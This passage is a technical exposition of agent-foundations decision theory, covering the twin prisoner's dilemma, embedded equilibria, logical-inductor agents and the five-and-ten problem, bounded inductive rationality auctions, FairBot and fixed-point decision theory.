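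They also prove that under a universal simplicity prior, an agent's policy and its environment always have positive mutual information, which is the average of the formula above over all universes. The agent may still consider it unlikely that it will meet a copy of itself. In the example, there could be up to 2^100 strangers with 100-bit policies. Their combined weight could be 2^(−100), about a thousand times the copy's weight of 2^(−110). The agent would then need evidence, such as a common manufacturer or a long record of identical behaviour, before it considered a copy likely.

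### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The question of what to do about such a correlation is older than the theory. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you play one round against a copy of yourself. You can't communicate, and you care only about your own payoff. The table shows what you receive, using the payoffs from before.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

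Suppose the copy isn't quite perfect and makes the same move as you with probability 0.9.

- If you cooperate, you can expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7.
- If you defect, you can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

By this calculation you should cooperate, as you should whenever the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6, so positive mutual information between the players isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

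The calculation assumes evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. Causal decision theory counts only what an action would bring about. If your choice has no effect on the copy's, it therefore uses the same probability c that the copy cooperates for both of your moves. Cooperating is then worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c, so defecting is better by 1 + c, whatever c is.

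Both calculations can start from the same beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its opponent is an exact copy of it and a 20% chance that the opponent chooses its move by tossing a fair coin. It also considers its own two moves equally likely. Its prior over universes is then as follows.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 45% | 5% |
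| Agent defects | 5% | 45% |

An evidential agent conditions on its own move. If it cooperates, only the first row remains, and the opponent cooperates with probability 45/50 = 0.9. A causal agent doesn't update on its own move, so for either choice it uses the overall probability that the opponent cooperates, which is 0.5. It values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, so it defects.

Causal decision theorists, such as the philosopher David Lewis, accept that the moves are correlated but deny that this is a reason to cooperate. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but holding the needle up doesn't prevent rain. Similarly, the players' common program explains both moves, and neither move influences the other. Whatever the copy does, you get more by defecting. An evidential theorist can answer that cooperators in this game receive 2.7 on average and defectors only 1.4. The causal theorist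 replies that cooperators do better because they tend to face cooperative opponents, and that their own choice doesn't cause those opponents to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential approach partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models are trained to estimate conditional probabilities. The first reason won't persuade someone who thinks cooperating here is a mistake, and the second is about convenience. *Embedded Agency* mentions another possibility, that you control the moves of your exact copies because your decision and theirs are the same computation. You would then have less control over agents that were less similar to you, but Demski and Garrabrant leave open how to calculate how much.

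### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, because each player could gain by defecting while the other's move stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define equilibria that allow for correlated beliefs. A set of policies and beliefs is an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe, including what its actions are evidence for.
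2. For any event in the course of play, the probability that each agent gives it differs from the true probability by at most ε.

An embedded equilibrium is the objective counterpart, in which each policy is the best one given the similarities that really exist between the agents.

The convergence theorem applies to repeated games in which the players see all moves and know their own payoffs. If every agent has a grain of truth about the universe, the agents eventually play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, for any ε > 0. Under additional conditions, they also approach an objective one. In more general environments, where each agent may observe different things, they converge to a version of the subjective equilibrium that allows correlations between their private histories.

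The theorem doesn't imply that the agents cooperate, since the second condition tests beliefs only against what happens. Suppose two agents defect in nearly every round, and each believes that the other would defect even if it cooperated itself. Ignoring effects on later rounds, each expects about 0 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting, so both keep defecting. If the agents nearly always cooperate instead, and each believes that its own defection would coincide with the other's, each expects about 3 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting, so both keep cooperating. Both patterns can satisfy the definition, because the belief that sustains each one is about a move the agents hardly ever make.

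An agent can also have unreasonable beliefs about actions it considers very unlikely. The probability of a percept after an action is undefined if the agent gives the action zero probability, so Meulemans and colleagues require every possible history to have positive probability. They note that this is easy to achieve, for example by including a universe of pure noise. But if every other universe rules out an action, an agent that considers taking it must conclude that it lives in the noisy universe, where nothing it does matters, so its forecast is well defined but useless for judging the action.

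### No limit on thinking time

Reflective oracles allow agents to reason about each other without contradiction, but they remove logical uncertainty instead of modelling it. Suppose two agents bet on whether a digit of π too far out to calculate in practice is a 7. Each can ask the oracle about a machine that calculates the digit and outputs 1 if it is a 7 and 0 otherwise. The machine would eventually halt, so the oracle must answer correctly. The agents get this answer in a single step, so they never face the uncertainty that a reasoner with limited time would.

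Agents with a reflective oracle have unlimited processing power, like AIXI, and so are logically omniscient, which Demski and Garrabrant count as a major limitation. These agents can be part of the world they reason about, but they don't have to be much smaller than it. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also have a fixed list of possible actions and percepts, so the theory doesn't cover a robot whose boundary with the world is unclear.

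The oracle is limit-computable, so two agents could act on the provisional answers from a search stopped after a million stages. But the convergence theorems apply only to the finished oracle. The provisional answers might be wrong about either agent, and if the agents stopped their searches at different stages, their answers might disagree. These theorems therefore give no guidance on what two players should believe if each has only one minute to predict the other.

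## Agents whose beliefs come from a logical inductor

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't act on them. Garrabrant and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their algorithm that "it is not a decision-making algorithm". An agent also needs a rule that turns prices into choices.

The simplest rule uses conditional prices. On day n, the agent takes the action a that maximises

Eₙ(U | the agent takes a on day n),

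which is the inductor's expected value for the utility U, given that the agent takes a. The agent is a program, so "the agent takes a on day n" is a sentence of arithmetic and has a price. The rule is a form of evidential decision theory. Unlike the agents that use reflective oracles, this one is computable, and it can be uncertain about the results of long calculations.

### Five dollars or ten

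Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10 each day, and its utility is the number of dollars divided by ten. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a logical inductor whose beliefs lead the agent to end up taking the $5 every time.

In this inductor, one trader starts with most of the wealth. It bets that taking $5 would give a utility of 0.5, which is true, and that taking $10 would give a utility of 0, which is false. Each bet is conditional on its action and is void if the agent doesn't take that action. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5. The trader's true bet is settled correctly and its false bet is void, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

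A better-informed trader can't profit from the error. Suppose a share of "the agent takes $10" costs 1 cent, and a share of "the agent takes $10 and gets a utility of 1" costs a hundredth of a cent. The trader can sell one share of the first sentence and use the cent to buy 100 shares of the second. If the agent took the $10, the trader would gain $99. But the agent takes the $5, so all the shares are worthless and the trader gains nothing.

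Provability induction does not prevent this. The inductor learns to price the easy theorem "if the agent takes $10, its utility is 1" near $1, but an if-then sentence is also true whenever its condition is false, so a price near $1 implies little about an action the agent never takes. For example, the inductor could price "the agent takes $10" at 1 cent and "the agent takes $10 and gets nothing" at 0.99 cents. The theorem's price can then be about 99 cents, even though the probability of getting nothing, conditional on taking $10, is 99%. As the theorem's price approaches $1, both small prices can shrink to zero while their ratio stays the same.

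One repair is to modify the inductor so that every sentence already proved is priced at exactly $1 and the prices are exactly consistent with "and", "or" and "not". "The agent takes $10 and gets nothing" is then priced at exactly zero, and the agent takes the $10. This works only if the agent has time to prove what each action leads to, and the reason for using an inductor is that the agent often lacks that time.

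AIXI had the same problem with a lever it never pulled. In both cases, the error persists only if it makes an untaken action look bad. If a trader instead pushed the expected utility of taking $5 up to 0.9, the agent would take the $5 and get 0.5, so the trader would lose money every day.

### The order of the traders

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm works with any ordering of the traders, but it gives much more weight to those near the top of the list, so the order can determine what the agent does.

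A simplified market for the utility of taking $10 shows how. Let p be the conditional expectation, and suppose that a pessimist orders w × (0 − p) shares while an informed trader orders v × (1 − p). The orders cancel at

p = v/(v + w).

If the pessimist is first on the list, the informed trader is eleventh, and the weight halves with each place, then w is 1,024 times v. The expected utility of taking $10 is about 0.001, so the agent takes the $5. If the two traders swap places, that expected utility is about 0.999, so the agent takes the $10 and the pessimist loses money on every bet. Both orders produce a logical inductor, so the logical induction criterion doesn't determine which action the agent takes, even in a problem this easy.

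A trader with most of the wealth and a false belief is a worst case. The behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse in detail, so it isn't clear how often an ordinary list of traders would have this effect.

Another suggestion is to give money to traders who bet that each action has a probability of at least 1%. This would make the agent less sure that it will take the $5, but it wouldn't cost the pessimist anything, because the pessimist loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10.

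### Forced exploration

Garrabrant therefore considers an agent that explores. If the price of "the agent takes $10" falls below some small threshold ε, the agent takes the $10, and it applies the same rule to the $5. Otherwise it maximises expected utility as before.

With ε at 1%, an agent that usually takes the $5 can't be certain of doing so, because certainty would make it take the $10. As with other sentences that depend on their own prices, the price of "the agent takes $10" stays close to the threshold, and the traders can't tell when the agent will explore. On the days it does, the bets about the $10 are settled and the pessimist loses money. The agent learns to take the $10 on all but about 1% of days.

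The obvious cost, as with the exploring versions of AIXI, is that a single exploratory action can do permanent damage.

A less obvious drawback is that an action can have different consequences when the agent takes it to explore than when the agent chooses it after deliberation. In particular, other agents may be able to predict the deliberate choice but not the exploration. In Garrabrant's example, the agent receives the money it takes, as in the original problem, plus a bonus of $100 multiplied by the probability its inductor assigns to it taking the $5.

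| The agent's habit | Probability of taking $5 | Total if it takes $5 | Total if it takes $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always takes $5 | 99% | $104 | $109 |
| Nearly always takes $10 | 1% | $6 | $11 |

An agent that habitually takes the $5 would receive $104 on most days. But on the days when it explores, it finds that taking the $10 brings $5 more, because its inductor didn't predict the exploration, so the bonus stays the same. The agent learns to take the $10, the bonus shrinks, and it ends up with $11 a day.

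This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a smaller sum in an open box. Causal decision theorists would accept the agent's reasoning, because on any given day its action doesn't affect the bonus. The agent was supposed to follow evidential decision theory, which usually recommends leaving the smaller sum, but exploration has changed what its actions are evidence for.

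The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to copy the agent's move. If both begin by cooperating, the opponent doesn't predict the agent's occasional exploratory defections, so the agent gets a payoff of 5 from them instead of 3. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both get 1.

### Trusting a successor

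An agent that can rewrite its own program or build a successor needs to judge whether the resulting agent will do well. The self-trust theorem helps if the new agent uses the same inductor and has run it for longer, because the original agent then approximately trusts the new agent's confident beliefs.

But an agent can trust its successor's beliefs and still not want it to act on them. In another of Garrabrant's examples, a fair coin determines a bit each day. The agent sees the bit, but a very powerful predictor doesn't. The agent takes either $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also receives up to $100, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

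An agent that always takes the $10 receives an average of $10. If it took the $5 whenever the bit was 0, it would receive $5 on those days and $110 on the others, or $57.50 on average. Before it sees the bit, it would therefore like to commit to this policy. Once it sees a 0, however, it cannot gain the bonus that day, so the $10 is better. If it sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done after a 0. So the agent learns to take the $10 every time.

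Tomorrow's agent will know the bit, so today's agent has good reason to trust its beliefs. Today's agent would still prefer to replace tomorrow's agent with one that ignores the bit's effect on its immediate interests. A Bayesian agent can solve this problem by going back to its prior and choosing the best policy from there, an approach called updateless decision theory. Logical inductors have no such prior, since their prices don't come from conditioning an earlier set of prices on new facts. Garrabrant considers the problem important because it resembles ordinary situations such as keeping a secret or bluffing at poker.

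A more positive theorem shows that agents of this kind can trust their own future actions to a limited extent. The agent chooses 0 or 1 each day, and its utility is a known, continuous function of the whole sequence of choices. It picks the option with the higher expected utility, assuming it will keep choosing by the same rule. In the limit, it doesn't expect to gain by replacing a fixed number of its next choices with those from any efficiently computable list of zeros and ones.

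For a single choice, this follows from the agent's rule, because the agent picks the option that looks better. For two choices, the result also depends on the agent's present expectations matching what it expects to think tomorrow, when it will again pick the better-looking option. The argument extends to more choices in the same way, one day at a time.

The theorem depends on several restrictions:

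- **The number of choices is fixed.** Each step of the argument introduces an error that disappears only in the limit. If the number of steps grew over time, new errors could appear faster than the old ones shrank.
- **The agent can write out the alternative in advance.** A useful successor would respond to what it observed and might need as much computation as the agent itself. The theorem doesn't cover it.
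- **The agent remembers its past choices.** If its later self has forgotten them, the later self may be wrong about which situation it is in, and its opinion is less useful today.
- **The utility function is known.** The agent can then calculate what an untaken choice would have brought, which removes the difficulty with the $5 and the $10. It also rules out environments that respond to predictions of the agent.

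Without a known utility function, the agent would have to use conditional prices for long sequences of unusual actions. If it took each one with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, a sequence of ten would have a probability of 10^(−20). A conditional price is the ratio of two prices, so a tiny error in either could then completely change it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent expects the same utility from "whatever I choose" as from the particular option it chooses, even if its last few choices had been different. This can fail in a hostile environment that predicts the agent's choice and rewards only the other option. "Whatever I choose" is then worth 0, but the agent can't predict its own choice, so it values each particular option at 1/2. Such an agent would have a reason to replace itself.

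### Hypotheses that pay for their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the idea of a market directly to decisions, instead of adding a decision rule to an inductor. The agent faces a series of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. In round t it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory never refers to the reward that another option would have brought.

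A hypothesis also names an option and a reward in each round. These are its recommendation and its promise. If the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate, the hypothesis outpromises the agent. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, is one that meets two conditions:

1. **It doesn't overestimate.** The average of its estimates minus its rewards is at most zero in the limit.
2. **It covers every hypothesis in a given class.** Any hypothesis that outpromises it infinitely often must fail when tested. A test is a round in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends, and the record of a hypothesis is the sum of rₜ minus its promise over all its tests. This record must tend to minus infinity along the rounds in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent.

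A BRIA can't keep taking the $5. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises a reward of 1. Taking the $10 always gives exactly that reward, so the hypothesis's record is always zero. The agent can therefore estimate less than 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since it isn't allowed to overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, which is possible only if it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

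Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis has wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round.

Suppose one hypothesis recommends the $5, promises 0.9 and has a wealth of 2. A second also recommends the $5 but makes a more accurate promise of 0.5. A third recommends the $10 and promises 1, but has a wealth of only 0.3. Ignoring the allowance, the auction begins as follows.

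| Round | Winning bid | Reward | Winner's remaining wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After four rounds, the exaggerating hypothesis can't bid more than about 0.5. The allowance slowly increases the wealth of the hypothesis that recommends the $10. When that wealth reaches, say, 0.51 and exceeds the other bids, the hypothesis wins, pays 0.51 and receives 1. Its wealth is now 1, so it can bid its full promise in the next round.

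No hypothesis in this auction can bet that another's recommendation will turn out badly. A hypothesis that is pessimistic about the $10 can only promise a low reward, which doesn't reduce any other hypothesis's bid. In the inductor's market, a pessimistic trader could lower the price of an action and so prevent the test that would have proved the trader wrong.

Each hypothesis must receive an infinite total allowance, so that it can always recover from a run of bad luck, but the average amount paid out per round must tend to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. No hypothesis can have negative wealth, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. With this formula, the total allowance is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round.

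### What the criterion guarantees

If a program can list the hypotheses and each runs within a given time limit, the auction needs only slightly more time than that limit. The extra factor must grow without bound, but it can grow as slowly as one likes. It can't be avoided altogether. If a BRIA ran within the same limit as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, so it wouldn't cover it. (This assumes that the agent often has at least two options and an estimate below 1.)

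Another theorem shows that if an efficient program can find an option in each round that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ in the limit. The proof applies the argument about the $10 to the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ.

This theorem also covers a problem that a logically omniscient agent cannot solve. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose, and the other option would then always be worth more. A BRIA learns to choose the first option in nearly every round, because the second gives 0 whenever the BRIA tries it.

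A similar result holds for pseudorandom payoffs. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a fixed payment of 0.4 or the value of the 2^t-th binary digit of π. A hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, the tests pay 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record grows and the agent must accept its promise. The same holds for every promise below 0.5, so in the limit the agent earns at least 0.5 per round on average. If the fixed payment were 0.6, the agent would learn to take that instead.

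The promises are needed because the agent may test a hypothesis mostly in rounds where all the options are poor. Suppose the options are amounts of money, and the agent tests "take the largest amount" only when all the amounts are small. A worse rule might then have a higher average reward because the agent tested it in better rounds. But if "take the largest amount" promises exactly the largest amount available, the reward matches the promise in every round, and the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis.

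Many theories of learning require an agent to minimise regret, the difference between its reward and the reward the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can lead to lower rewards when the environment predicts the agent. In one of their examples, an agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 is worth 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 is worth p/4 more than option 1. An agent that always takes option 1 gets a reward of 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only 0.25.

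The BRIA criterion has its own limitations. All its guarantees concern averages in the limit, and the agent considers only the current round's reward. The agent also has to test any hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the agent expects. If a hypothesis promises a reward of 1 for pressing a button that ends all future rewards, the agent has to test it even if another hypothesis predicts that result. The criterion handles such traps no better than the exploring versions of AIXI do.

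BRIAs also have no general beliefs about logic. They estimate the reward of the option they choose, whereas a logical inductor assigns a price to every sentence. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could provide both. They conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build BRIAs.

### Playing against other agents

Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only the current round. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play in a two-player game that gives each player more than its maximin payoff, there are two BRIAs whose moves converge to a pattern as close to it as one likes. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed move, whatever the other does.

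With the payoffs used earlier, a player who defects gets at least 1, so the maximin payoff is 1. Mutual cooperation, which pays both players 3, is therefore possible. It is also possible that one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only half the time, which pays them 1.5 and 4 on average. The theorem's only restriction on all BRIAs is that each player's average payoff must be at least its maximin payoff in the limit, provided that their hypotheses include the simplest fixed strategies.

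The proof shows how cooperation can survive. Both agents estimate a reward between 1 and 3, say 2, and cooperate in most rounds. Occasionally, one of them tests the hypotheses that predict a reward above 2, and the other defects in exactly those rounds. An agent that tests "defect and get 5" therefore gets only 1, and the hypothesis loses credibility.

This requires the two agents to coordinate their tests and punishments using shared randomness. The theorem shows that cooperation is consistent with the criterion, but not that two independently designed BRIAs would achieve it. The paper's conclusion mentions a justification of Nash equilibrium play, but the theorem allows cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is not a Nash equilibrium. The conclusion also lists convergence to mixed Nash equilibria as an open question.

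Programs that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If there is a proof that two FairBots cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that they cooperate. Löb's theorem, which prevents a proof-based reasoner from trusting itself, therefore lets two FairBots cooperate.

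FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, which helps little with an unfamiliar opponent whose code is hard to analyse. Levine suggests that while the agent has no proof, a logical inductor could supply a degree of confidence through its price for "the opponent cooperates". The agent would still need a way to use this price. To judge whether the opponent would cooperate in response to its own cooperation, the agent needs a conditional price, which may be badly wrong if it has never cooperated.

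### Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

All the agents so far choose from a given list of actions. *FixDT* (fixed-point decision theory) describes how an agent can work without such a list. Suppose a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot's probability that it will turn on is above 50%. The motor then turns on if the robot is certain it will, and stays off if the robot is certain it won't. Either belief would be accurate, so the robot can adopt whichever has the better consequences. An action is then just a part of the world that responds to the agent's beliefs.

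The agent has a function that takes any set of probabilities and returns the probabilities that would be correct if the agent held the original set. The agent must choose a fixed point, which is a set of probabilities that the function leaves unchanged, and it chooses the one with the highest expected utility. The function must be continuous to guarantee that a fixed point exists, as must the traders' strategies in a logical inductor's market.

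This function is hard to learn from experience because the agent observes only what happens after it has settled on one fixed point. Suppose there is a good fixed point and a bad one, and a false hypothesis implies that only the bad one exists. If the agent settles on the bad one, the false hypothesis and the true one make the same predictions, so no observation can distinguish them. *FixDT* compares this to the problem of untaken actions and names BRIAs as perhaps the best remedy, but does not propose a way to combine the two.

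Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. If the motor always turns on when the robot is 90% sure that it will, the robot's probability is pushed towards 100%. But the environment can also push beliefs towards a bad outcome. For example, when a news service forecasts bank failures, each forecast may frighten customers and cause slightly more failures than it predicted. Correcting the forecasts upwards then causes even more failures. One could design motors that respond only to beliefs in good outcomes, but then the motor would determine the decision.

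A recent proposal applies this idea to logical inductors. If some of an inductor's beliefs control a machine, the inductor should learn that these beliefs come true when it holds them. These beliefs can then be defined as its actions, and its goals as the statements that it considers likely and that depend on those actions.

The proposal also treats the order of the traders as a source of preferences. On this view, the agent that always takes the $5 prefers the $5 and isn't making a mistake, and a utility function that ranks the $10 higher is the wrong description of it. Different orders would produce agents with different characters, all equally rational by the logical induction criterion.

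This interpretation fits the agent's behaviour but makes a preference hard to distinguish from an error. The agent takes the $5 because it expects the $10 to be worth nothing. If it took the $10 once, the trader responsible for that expectation would lose money and the agent might change its habit, which suggests a false belief rather than a preference for smaller sums. A defender can reply that preferences are only a way of predicting behaviour, so there is no further fact about what the agent wants.

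The proposal's definition of an action includes some things that nobody would ordinarily call actions. If choice consists of uncertainty about one's own conclusions, the proposal also implies that an inductor gradually loses its ability to choose, because its prices converge. The order of the traders is a poor model of how a limited reasoner decides what to ignore, since the algorithm still has to run every trader eventually, however little weight that trader has.
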